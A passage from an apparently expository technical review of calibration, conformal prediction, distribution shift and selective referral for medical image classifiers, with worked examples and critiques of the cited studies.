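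The size of the improvement is uncertain because the comparison methods gave strange results. When Zhong and colleagues calibrated on all the hospital patients together, coverage varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Random splits should produce that much variation only if the calibration or test set has fewer than 20 cases. When they calibrated each subgroup separately, the average gap was 19.7 points. Coverage above the 90% target can add at most 10 points to a subgroup's gap, so some subgroups must have been far below the target. Either some subgroups were tiny or something went wrong with the comparison.

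Calibrating separately for each subgroup also did badly in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), which predicts the course of Alzheimer's disease using bands of values instead of sets of labels. Coverage was too low in 71% of the high-risk subgroups, compared with 44% with calibration on all patients together. In one rare subgroup, the band shrank to a fifth of the usual width. The guarantee for a subgroup is an average over possible calibration sets, so it is little help to a hospital that has drawn one small, unrepresentative set.

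*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested prediction sets on images of oral cancer and skin lesions, and found fairly stable coverage across most subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex and smoking. The subgroups differed mainly in the size of their sets. This is better than a difference in coverage, because a doctor can see when a set is large but not when it omits the correct diagnosis.

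### Does a set of three diagnoses help?

A set of three diagnoses is useful if all three require the same next step. For example, if all three are infections that respond to the same antibiotic, the doctor can prescribe it without knowing which one the patient has. If the diagnoses require different treatments, the set shows that the case is unclear, but not which test would distinguish between them.

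The set also leaves out the probabilities. At the cut-off used earlier, a patient with shares of 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08 gets the same three labels as one with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. A doctor who treats a disease whenever its probability is above 5% cannot apply that rule from the set alone. If a disease is not in the set, this patient's risk of having it may still be above 5%, because the 5% miss rate is an average over all patients and all labels.

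Calibrating separately for each true label makes it clearer what a label's absence from a prediction set means. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have tuberculosis and the sets include it for 95 of them. If 500 sets leave tuberculosis out, 5 of those 500 patients have it, a risk of 1%. A doctor could compare this risk with a treatment threshold, but it changes with the prevalence, as does the error rate of a "normal" label.

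Large sets are the other difficulty. Zhong and colleagues treat sets with more than half of the possible labels as a warning sign, because they tell doctors little and give them more to think about. Sets that average 3.87 labels out of four rule out almost nothing. Trials are needed to show whether doctors decide better with sets than with a single answer. In theory, a calibrated probability for each diagnosis seems more useful than a set alone, and software can show both.

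### Guarantees for missed findings

Missing one of three findings on an X-ray is less serious than missing all three, but ordinary coverage counts both as one miss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that instead bounds the average of a loss the developer chooses.

Suppose a network scores many findings separately and the software reports every finding above a cut-off. The loss for a patient is the share of true findings that the report leaves out. Lowering the cut-off makes the report longer and can only reduce this loss. The developer picks the highest cut-off at which

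$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the $n$ calibration patients. The second term assumes the worst about the new patient, a loss of 1. With 1,000 patients and a target of 5%, the average loss on the calibration set can be at most 4.905%.

The proof resembles the earlier one. Because the formula assigns the new patient the largest possible loss, the cut-off is at least as cautious as the one the developer would choose if the new patient's findings were known. With that second cut-off, the losses of all 1,001 patients average at most 5%. The new patient is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected loss is at most 5%.

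Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on a network that marks the pixels of polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. They used 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. This is close to the 10% limit, but the limit applies only to the average. Missing 10% on average could mean losing the edge of every polyp, which may not matter much, or missing one polyp in ten entirely.

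The method also needs a loss that never rises as the report gets longer. The share of reported findings that are false alarms can rise or fall as findings are added, and with such a loss the algorithm can miss its target by almost any amount. Two papers relax this condition. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces it with stability, which is roughly how little the result changes when one case is removed from the calibration data. The guarantee loosens as the choice of cut-off becomes less stable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the possible excess over the target shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, where $m$ is the number of candidate cut-offs and $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With 100 cut-offs and 1,000 cases this is about 0.07, before any constant factor. That is larger than a target of 5%,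 so such a target would need far more data for the guarantee to be useful.

### When calibration cases and patients differ

Exchangeability fails if the new patients come from a different population. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, developers calibrate MRI software on equal numbers of infants and adults, but only 5% of the patients it is later used on are infants. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration case by its group's share of the new patients divided by its share of the calibration data. Infants get a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and adults 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. The cut-off is the lowest score for which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least 95% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's weight.

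This weighting restores the 95% guarantee under two further assumptions. The chance of disease given the scan must be the same in both populations, and the developer must know the weights. Counting patients gives the weights for age groups, but nobody knows the exact weights for a new scanner that changes every pixel slightly. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, so in this example 1,000 cases are about as informative as 550 equally weighted ones. If the calibration set contains no infants, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

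For populations that drift slowly, the developer can give recent cases more weight. The coverage is then at least

$$1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\tilde{w}_i$ is the share of the weight on case $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ measures how far its distribution is from the new patient's, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every $\epsilon_i$ were 0.02, coverage could drop from 95% to 91%. The formula assumes nothing about the kind of drift, but nobody can calculate the result, because the $\epsilon_i$ are unknown.

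Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), avoids estimating the change and reacts to misses instead. The software aims for a miss rate $\alpha_t$ on patient $t$ and then updates it, as *When World Models Lie* (2026) writes out:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ changes. With a target of 5% and $\lambda = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

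The long-run miss rate approaches 5% however the patient data change. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the software lists every label and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises. If it goes above 1, the software lists no labels and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. Because $\alpha_t$ therefore stays close to the range from 0 to 1, its changes after misses and successes must nearly cancel over a long series, which keeps the miss rate near 5%. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the miss rate must be within about 1 percentage point of the target after 10,000 patients, but only within about 10 points after 1,000.

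A guarantee on the long-run average is weak, because software could satisfy it by listing every label for 19 of every 20 patients and none for the other. Gibbs and Candès had a stronger bound for shorter periods, but it required knowing the size of the shift, assuming a particular statistical model of the data, and never retraining the network during use. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) modifies the method and removes all three requirements.

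Both versions need the true label soon after each prediction. In medicine, the label may take months to arrive, and it may never arrive if the doctor sends the patient home without further tests.

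## What happens when patients, scanners or hospitals change?

A network's scores can match the error rates at the hospital where they were calibrated and be badly wrong at the next one. One possible reason is prevalence shift, where the disease is more or less common at the new hospital. For example, a tuberculosis clinic sees far more tuberculosis than a van that screens the general public. Another reason is acquisition shift, where the images look different because of a new scanner, new settings or a different operator. The same finding can also mean something different in a new place. In a region where many people have had tuberculosis, healed scars can cause the same shadows as active disease. Two hospitals may also define a disease differently. These changes often happen together, but only a change in prevalence can be corrected exactly without new labelled images.

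### When only the prevalence changes

Suppose a network detects pneumonia on X-rays by looking for one kind of shadow, which appears in 45% of people with pneumonia and 5% of people without it. Its developers calibrated it on 1,000 people with pneumonia and 1,000 without. The shadow appeared in 450 of the first group and 50 of the second, so the network gives an X-ray with the shadow a pneumonia score of 0.9. A clinic then uses the network on 2,000 people, of whom only 100 (5%) have pneumonia. The shadow appears in 45 of them and in 95 of the other 1,900. Of the 140 people with a score of 0.9, only 45 (32%) have pneumonia.

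Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any score. If $p$ is a score calibrated at prevalence $\pi$, the correct probability $p'$ at prevalence $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of disease before seeing the X-ray fall from 1 to 1/19, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/19 = 0.47. This gives a probability of 0.47/1.47 = 0.32. The table gives the correction for other scores and prevalences.

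| Score calibrated at 50% | At 10% prevalence | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

If a doctor treats patients whose risk is at least 5%, the right cut-off on the uncorrected scores at 5% prevalence is 0.5. A doctor who kept using 0.05 would treat people whose real risk was as low as 0.3%.

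The correction subtracts the same amount from every case's logit, here ln 19, or about 2.9. This is Platt scaling with only a shift, which temperature scaling cannot reproduce.

The formula works only if the original scores were calibrated, the estimate of the new prevalence is good, and images of ill people and of healthy people each look the same as before. The last condition often fails when a network moves from a hospital to a screening programme, because screening finds milder disease. If the shadow appeared in only 20% of the clinic's pneumonia patients, a score of 0.9 would mean a risk of 17% instead of 32%.

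Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the correction on 30 medical image tasks, from bowel endoscopy to brain MRI. They calibrated each network on one part of the data, then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, even after temperature scaling. A method that combined a temperature with a shift, and weighted the calibration cases by the expected prevalences, kept the error close to zero. It still worked when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong. On the 24 tasks with two labels, it reduced the penalty assigned to wrong decisions by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration.

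This is good evidence that the correction works when its conditions hold. They held here by design, because Godau and colleagues changed only the mix of classes and kept the images within each class from the same source. The researchers still call for validation on real data from each new site. Few researchers seem to make such a correction. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

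### When the images change

The best-known evidence on changed images comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test set, covering 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The labels and the mix of classes stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of image appearance. The table gives the median ECE across the corrupted versions, then the ECE that the worst quarter exceeded.

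| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased, and good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to corrupted ones. Ensembles held up best, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage probably did not come from their size alone.

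The ensembles' advantage was less clear outside photographs. Ovadia and colleagues also predicted clicks on advertisements and simulated shift by randomly replacing some of the input data. On the changed data, ensembles had a median ECE of 0.100, against 0.097 for a single network. Correcting the single network's scores on the original data with temperature scaling made them worse on the changed data, raising the median ECE to 0.113. In a test on bacterial DNA that included sequences from bacteria not among the network's labels, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or higher.

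Hekler and colleagues found that newer image networks can behave differently than older ones when images are corrupted. However, the warning about temperature scaling still applies to some of the newer networks.

### Thyroid, carotid and fetal ultrasound

Moving a system to a new hospital usually changes both the patients and the images. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) developed an ensemble of five networks on 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, 71% of them malignant. They recalibrated each network and set all the thresholds, then applied the system unchanged to 614 images from another public dataset, 38% of them malignant.

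The AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and the ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190. In a sample of 614, a perfectly calibrated ensemble would have an average ECE of about 0.05 at most, so chance does not explain the rise. The system sent an image to a radiologist if its networks disagreed or the probability of cancer was intermediate, and otherwise recommended for or against a biopsy. With the same settings, the share sent to a radiologist rose from 31% to 63%. Under a stricter setting that Sadib and colleagues had chosen in advance for this test, it was 84%.

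The system therefore became more cautious on the new images, but not cautious enough. Under the matched settings, 95% of the nodules it recommended for biopsy were malignant in the original data, compared with 62% in the new data. The lower prevalence of malignancy explains only part of this drop. In the original data, the system recommended a biopsy for 80% of malignant nodules and 10% of benign ones. If those rates had held, the malignant share would have fallen only to 83%. Instead, the rates changed to 58% and 22%, so the system had also become worse at distinguishing malignant nodules from benign ones.

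Sadib and colleagues could not separate the causes of the loss. The datasets came from different sources and their images were cropped differently, so some of the loss may come from data preparation rather than from patients or scanners. The original results may also be too favourable, because the data had no patient identifiers and images of one patient could have been in both the training and test sets. The study did not compare the ensemble with a single network on the new images or try local recalibration, so it does not show whether the ensemble helped or how much of the loss could be recovered.

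All three kinds of change happened at once in a study of the carotid arteries in the neck. Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, trained networks on part of a collection of 1,378 ultrasound images, 27% of them from high-risk patients. They tested the networks on 87 images from a hospital in Athens, 77% of them high-risk. In the original data, "high risk" meant that the patient had a cardiovascular event before the scan or within three years. In the Athens data, it meant that the patient had symptoms or an artery more than 70% blocked. A network could therefore have predicted the original outcome correctly and still been marked wrong.

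The table gives AUROCs for Monte Carlo dropout and for an ensemble of three different network designs.

| Task | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Finding high-risk patients, original data | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Finding high-risk patients, new hospital | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Ranking wrong answers as more uncertain, original data | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Ranking wrong answers as more uncertain, new hospital | 0.55 | 0.44 |
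| Telling new-hospital images from original ones | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Uncertainty was higher at the new hospital, as it should have been, but it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones there. Sarafi and colleagues conclude that dropout copes better with shift. That conclusion seems too strong, since only 20 of the 87 images were low-risk and an AUROC from so few can easily be off by 0.15. The networks were also weak on the original data, so they had little performance to lose.

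Few studies report calibration at all, which limits what reviews can show about how typical these losses are. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, reviewed 78 studies of networks that identify the standard view shown in a fetal ultrasound image. Only 19 reported any calibration measure. The median ECE was 0.08 on the studies' own test sets and 0.17 under shift.

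The figure of 0.17 comes from at most 19 studies, and probably fewer, but the review does not report how many tested calibration under shift. If the two medians come from different sets of studies, the difference between them may partly reflect which researchers chose to run the harder test. The types of shift also varied, and included a different scanner manufacturer, a different stage of pregnancy and artificial noise. The figure agrees in direction with the thyroid result, but it is not a reliable estimate of what a hospital should expect. The evidence on accuracy is somewhat broader. In 27 of the 78 studies, researchers tested a network on images from a centre that had supplied no training data, and accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points.

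### Why unlabelled images cannot reveal the error rate

A hospital that installs a network soon has thousands of images and scores, but few confirmed diagnoses. It cannot calculate the network's error rate from the images alone unless it makes assumptions about what has changed, because the same images are compatible with different labels.

The network that looks for one kind of shadow shows why. It labels an X-ray "pneumonia" if the shadow is present and "normal" otherwise. At the clinic, 7% of X-rays have the shadow, compared with 25% in the calibration data. One explanation is that pneumonia is rarer at the clinic. Another is covariate shift, in which the mix of X-rays has changed but each kind of X-ray is as likely as before to come from a patient with pneumonia.

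| | Calibration data | Clinic, if pneumonia is rarer | Clinic, if only the mix of X-rays changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with the shadow | 25% | 7% | 7% |
| Ill, among those with the shadow | 90% | 32% | 90% |
| Ill, among those without it | 37% | 3% | 37% |
| Wrong labels | 30% | 7.5% | 35% |

The clinic would see the same X-rays and scores in both cases. In one, the network makes far fewer errors than before, and in the other it makes more. Any method that uses only the X-rays and scores must give the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

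*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even with perfect knowledge of the old images and labels and of the new images, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images only if our assumptions allow just one relationship between those images and their labels. If two relationships remain possible, they differ on some images, and some classifier will be more accurate under one than under the other. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best possible classifier for the new site.

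With the right assumption, the problem can be easy. If the clinic knows that only the prevalence has changed, it can solve for the new prevalence $\pi'$ using the share of X-rays with the shadow:

$$0.45\,\pi' + 0.05\,(1-\pi') = 0.07$$

This gives $\pi' = 0.05$ and therefore the error rate of 7.5%. A rough idea of the true prevalence would also help, because the other explanation implies that 40% of the clinic's patients have pneumonia. But that knowledge has to come from a source other than the X-rays.

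### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence. It assumes that one confidence cut-off links scores to the error rate at both sites:

1. Recalibrate the network with temperature scaling on held-out cases from the original site.
2. Measure its error rate on those cases.
3. Find the cut-off that leaves the same share of those cases below it. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the cut-off falls just above the 100th lowest confidence, say at 0.72.
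4. Count the unlabelled cases at the new site with confidence below 0.72. If there are 230 in 1,000, the estimated error rate is 23%.

The method works as long as the new site, like the old one, has as many wrong answers above the cut-off as right answers below it, so the 230 low-confidence answers don't have to be the wrong ones.

A simpler estimator uses the average confidence as its estimate of accuracy, which works only if the scores stay calibrated. The table compares the average error of the two estimates after temperature scaling, in percentage points of accuracy. Garg and colleagues tried two versions of their method, and the table uses the one that measures confidence by entropy.

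| Change | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Animals, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The estimator did worst on new subgroups, where each label covers kinds of animal or object that were absent from training. This resembles a patient having a subtype of a known disease that was absent from the training data. An estimate that is off by 11 to 18 percentage points is of little use to a hospital that needs to know whether its error rate is 5% or 10%. Garg and colleagues did not test clinical images, and on the microscope images their method was hardly better than using the network's average confidence.

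They also analysed a simplified problem to find out when the method works. In this problem, the network relies on one feature that truly indicates the label and one misleading cue, like the portable X-ray machine that usually accompanies pneumonia. If only the cue's reliability changes, the estimate is correct given enough data. If the useful feature covers a narrower range at the new site, so that no case is as clear-cut as before, the method overestimates accuracy.

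This estimator would also give misleading results when a network is highly confident in unfamiliar settings. For example, it would show an improvement on the unfamiliar instruments that the surgical network confidently labelled "graspers".

### Local labels, recalibration and drift alarms

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of local cases and count the errors. This detects all three kinds of change because it measures the error rate itself. About 200 labelled cases give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 4,000. The sample must be random because a hospital that confirms the diagnosis only in patients whom the software flags will never find the cases that the software misses.

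The hospital can use the same labels to recalibrate the scores. If only the prevalence has changed, it only needs to estimate the new prevalence, but this takes a fair number of ill patients. With 50 ill patients in a sample of 1,000, the true prevalence could plausibly be anything from 3.8% to 6.5%, so a score of 0.9 from the earlier example would correspond to a risk between 0.26 and 0.38. If the images have changed too, the hospital needs to refit the whole calibration curve. Recalibration cannot restore lost discrimination. In the thyroid study, it could have produced calibrated probabilities on the new images, but with an AUROC of 0.787, many would have moved towards the middle of the scale, leaving more nodules for the radiologist.

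Periodic recalibration repeats this with recent cases, and the hospital has to choose how far back to go. If it confirms 50 diagnoses a week, 500 cases take ten weeks to collect. If a scanner is replaced halfway through, half the images come from the old scanner and half from the new one, and the fitted correction suits neither. The prevalence of seasonal diseases changes faster than this. If pneumonia prevalence rises from 5% in summer to 10% in winter, a correctly calibrated summer risk of 0.32 becomes 0.50. The hospital can make that adjustment at once with the prior-odds formula if it has a current estimate of prevalence.

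Drift alarms need no labels. The software compares recent images, features, scores or uncertainties with those from a reference period and warns staff when they differ. The carotid results suggest that large changes are easy to detect this way. An AUROC of 0.79 for telling the two sources apart is modest for a single image, but averaging the uncertainty over about 20 images would usually make the difference obvious. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If a network has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, a rise in prevalence from 5% to 10% increases the share of positive results from 14% to 18%. With 200 patients a week, the original 14% would vary between about 9% and 19% by chance, so the hospital would need several weeks of data to detect the rise.

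An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the change does harm. In the shadow example, the share of positive results drops from 25% to 7% whether the network's error rate falls to 7.5% or rises to 35%. A harmless software update that rescales the scores would also set off the alarm. It is more dangerous when the alarm fails to go off because the labels have changed but the images and scores have not. This can happen if a hospital adopts a new definition of high risk, or if a new infection causes the same shadows as an old one at the same rate.

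| Remedy | Prevalence | Appearance of images | Meaning of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of local labels | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Periodic recalibration | Corrects, after a delay | Corrects the scores, not the ranking | Corrects the scores if the labels use the new meaning |
| Drift alarm without labels | Detects if large | Detects if large | Can miss entirely |

Conformal methods for changing populations face the same constraint, since they need either known weights or a steady supply of true labels. An alarm is therefore most useful for deciding when to label extra cases. A hospital still needs to label a random sample of cases regularly, even when nothing appears to have changed.

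## Does setting aside uncertain cases remove the errors?

A hospital can use a random sample of labelled local cases to estimate how many of a network's answers are wrong, but not to identify the wrong answers for new patients. The usual plan is to refer the least confident answers to a person and accept the rest. This works only if the wrong answers are mostly among the least confident ones. Even a badly calibrated confidence score can meet this condition, because referral depends on how the score ranks the cases, not on its values.

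### The risk–coverage curve

The 100 X-rays used earlier to illustrate the ECE fall into four groups, with average confidence scores of 0.98, 0.92, 0.75 and 0.60. The table shows what happens if the software answers only for the most confident groups. Its last column gives what the error rate would be if every right answer had a higher confidence score than every wrong one.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate | With perfect ordering |
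|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 25% | 7 | 28% | 0% |
| Top two | 50% | 8 | 16% | 0% |
| Top three | 80% | 17 | 21% | 4% |
| All four | 100% | 23 | 23% | 23% |

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered cases, called the selective risk, against coverage. Here, referring half the cases lowers the error rate from 23% to 16%, but referring three quarters raises it to 28%, because the most confident answers are wrong more often than the next group. If case $i$ has score $s_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, the selective risk at threshold $\tau$ is

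$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

The loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing other losses, since accuracy is often a poor measure when one class is rare. For example, a hospital could assign a loss of 19 to a missed disease and 1 to a false alarm.

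Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this gives far too much weight to a few very confident mistakes. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, not just the answered ones. For the 100 X-rays, that gives 7%, 8%, 17% and 23%. The area under this second curve, the AUGRC, is the average chance that a case gets a wrong answer nobody reviews.

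AURC and AUGRC can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. Suppose two networks each make two errors in 1,000 answers. Network A's errors are its most and least confident answers, while network B's rank 400th and 500th by confidence. The AURC is 0.0075 for A and 0.0016 for B, so B looks almost five times better. The AUGRC is 0.00100 for A and 0.00110 for B, so A looks slightly better. At 90% coverage, A lets one error through and B lets two through. B's lead in AURC comes mostly from coverage so low that few hospitals would use the software. At that coverage, A's one confident error is a large share of the answers given.

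Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that switching to the AUGRC substantially changed their ranking on five of them. Both measures are for comparing methods. A hospital that has chosen its threshold needs the selective risk at that threshold, as they point out.

### The distance from a perfect ordering

If a network is right 90% of the time, a perfect ordering puts all its right answers first, so it can answer 90% of cases without errors. If it answers 95% of cases, some of those answers are wrong, and its accuracy on them is 90/95, or 94.7%. In general, with accuracy $a$ and coverage $c$, the best possible selective accuracy is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ above that.

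Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied why real networks fall short of this ideal. They divide the gap into five parts:

- label noise, because some inputs do not determine their label
- model limits, because the network does not always give the most probable label
- misordering, because the score ranks some unreliable answers above reliable ones
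- sampling error, because the test set is finite
- distribution shift and imperfect training.

Suppose a network with 87% accuracy answers for 500 of 1,000 patients and gets 92.6% of those answers right, 7.4 points short of the ideal 100%. If it had answered for the 500 patients on whom it is most reliable, it would have been right 98% of the time, so ranking patients in the wrong order accounts for 5.4 points. The best possible classifier would be right for 99% of those 500, so the model's limits account for 1 point and label noise for the remaining point. A better confidence score could recover only the 5.4 points.

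Their formula for this division needs a correction. For two labels, let $\eta$ be the probability that a patient's label is 1, and $\eta_h$ the probability that the network's answer is right. Write $\mathbb{E}_A$ for an average over the cases the network accepts, and $\mathbb{E}_*$ for an average over the same number of cases with the highest $\eta_h$. Leaving out sampling error and shift, the paper states that

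$$\text{gap} \le \mathbb{E}_A[1-\max(\eta,1-\eta)] + \mathbb{E}_A|\eta_h-\eta| + \bigl(\mathbb{E}_*[\eta_h]-\mathbb{E}_A[\eta_h]\bigr)$$

This fails when every patient has a 20% chance of label 1 and the classifier always answers 1. The classifier is right 20% of the time, so at 20% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100% and the gap is 0.8. The noise term is 0.2. The other two terms are zero, because all the patients are alike and $\eta_h$ equals $\eta$ whenever the answer is 1. The longer proof in the appendix uses the same terms, so it has the same problem.

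Two changes make the bound hold. The model-limit term becomes $\max(\eta,1-\eta)-\eta_h$, the accuracy lost by not giving the more probable label, and both the noise and model-limit terms are averaged over the cases with the highest $\eta_h$. This works because the two terms then sum to $1-\mathbb{E}_*[\eta_h]$, the error rate that even the best ordering by reliability would leave. In the example, noise becomes 0.2 and model limits 0.6, which add up to the gap. Averaging the terms over the network's own accepted cases would also give a valid bound, but would count misordering twice.

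Rabanser and Papernot changed one factor at a time and measured the whole gap, so their experiments do not depend on the formula. On two collections of photographs, larger networks came closer to the ideal than small ones. Accuracy at the same coverage was lower for photographs that annotators disagreed on more. The gap widened as images became more corrupted, and it was also wider on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

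They found a similar pattern when Gemma 3, Google's language model, answered multiple-choice questions. The gap, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller version, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. That contrast probably overstates the effect of label noise, because the questions were split by agreement between people and models, which also separated easy questions from hard ones.

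### Recalibration and the order of cases

Temperature scaling improved the ECE of three networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, but hardly changed the gap. An ensemble of five networks also improved the ECE, and it reduced the gap more than any other method in the comparison. This makes sense because averaging several networks can lower the confidence on one case and not another, while temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number.

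A temperature can reorder the cases by confidence only if there are three or more labels. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one case has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1 (0.58 against 0.51), and the second at a temperature of 3 (0.43 against 0.41). They argue that such swaps are very rare because they need finely tuned logits. That seems too strong, since any pair whose order reverses between a temperature of 1 and the fitted temperature will swap. Their measurements are better evidence than this argument that the effect is small.

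Some methods make the ordering worse. Histogram binning gives every case in a range the same score, so a threshold can no longer separate them. Rabanser and Papernot also cite a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which vector scaling, with its separate multiplier for each label, consistently made confidence scores less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

However, recalibration can help a great deal when it corrects the disease score instead of the confidence in the chosen label. The pneumonia predictor gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, so cases could only be referred at random. Once Platt scaling has lowered the confidence of its 180 "pneumonia" answers to 0.50, referring those leaves 10 errors among 820 answers, an error rate of 1.2% instead of 10%. The correction keeps the disease scores in the same order but changes which score gets the lowest confidence.

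Developers can test whether a better ordering of cases is possible by training a second, small network to predict the first network's errors from that network's features. If the second network predicts errors much better than the confidence score does, the score is missing usable information. Rabanser and Papernot found that the second network had little advantage over the score on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. On CIFAR-100, its advantage was large for the ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling, but small for the ensemble. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, its advantage was small only for the ensemble.

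Ensembles have some support in medicine too. Albzour and Lam describe a companion study to their work on cervical cells that combined the same two network designs on a different set of Pap smear images. The ensemble had half the AURC of the best single configuration and could answer substantially more cases before making an error, although its gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

### Intensive care: a failure of referral or of the measure?

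In a recent medical study, however, referring the most uncertain patients lowered the average AUROC on the rest. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, tested networks that predict which of 25 conditions a patient in intensive care has. Of the three designs that combined health records with chest X-rays, MedFuse did best, with an average AUROC of 0.739 before any referral. Lechuga López and colleagues then referred increasing numbers of the most uncertain patients, calculated the AUROC on the rest each time, and averaged the results. This "selective AUROC" was 0.705 for MedFuse. The other two designs also did worse with referral, dropping from 0.726 to 0.677 and from 0.707 to 0.661.

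Lechuga López and colleagues blame miscalibration that the ordinary ECE does not show. MedFuse's ECE averaged 2.08%, but it was 49.20% among patients who had the condition and 8.86% among those who did not. In all three designs, conditions with a higher ECE among patients who had them also tended to have a lower selective AUROC. They conclude that the networks are overconfident about rare conditions and therefore keep cases that a doctor should see while referring easier ones.

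Neither measurement supports this conclusion by itself. As with the pulse sensors, even a calibrated network can have a high ECE among the ill. If 10% of patients have a condition and a network gives everyone a score of 0.10, the ECE is zero overall but 90% among the ill. A doctor who sees that score does not know whether the patient is ill, and the score is correct for the group as a whole, since 10% of the patients who share it have the condition.

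A rough check using the study's own figures shows little sign that MedFuse was overconfident about acute heart attacks, though it was poor at telling patients who had one from those who didn't. If a network's scores are right on average, they must be too low for the ill by the same total amount as they are too high for everyone else. Heart attacks affected 8.57% of the training patients, and MedFuse's ECE for the condition was 86.93% among the ill and 8.05% among the others. Weighted by each group's share of patients, these errors nearly balance, at 7.5 and 7.4 points. The overall ECE was just 0.76%. These figures suggest that the network gave heart attack patients an average score of about 0.13 and other patients about 0.08.

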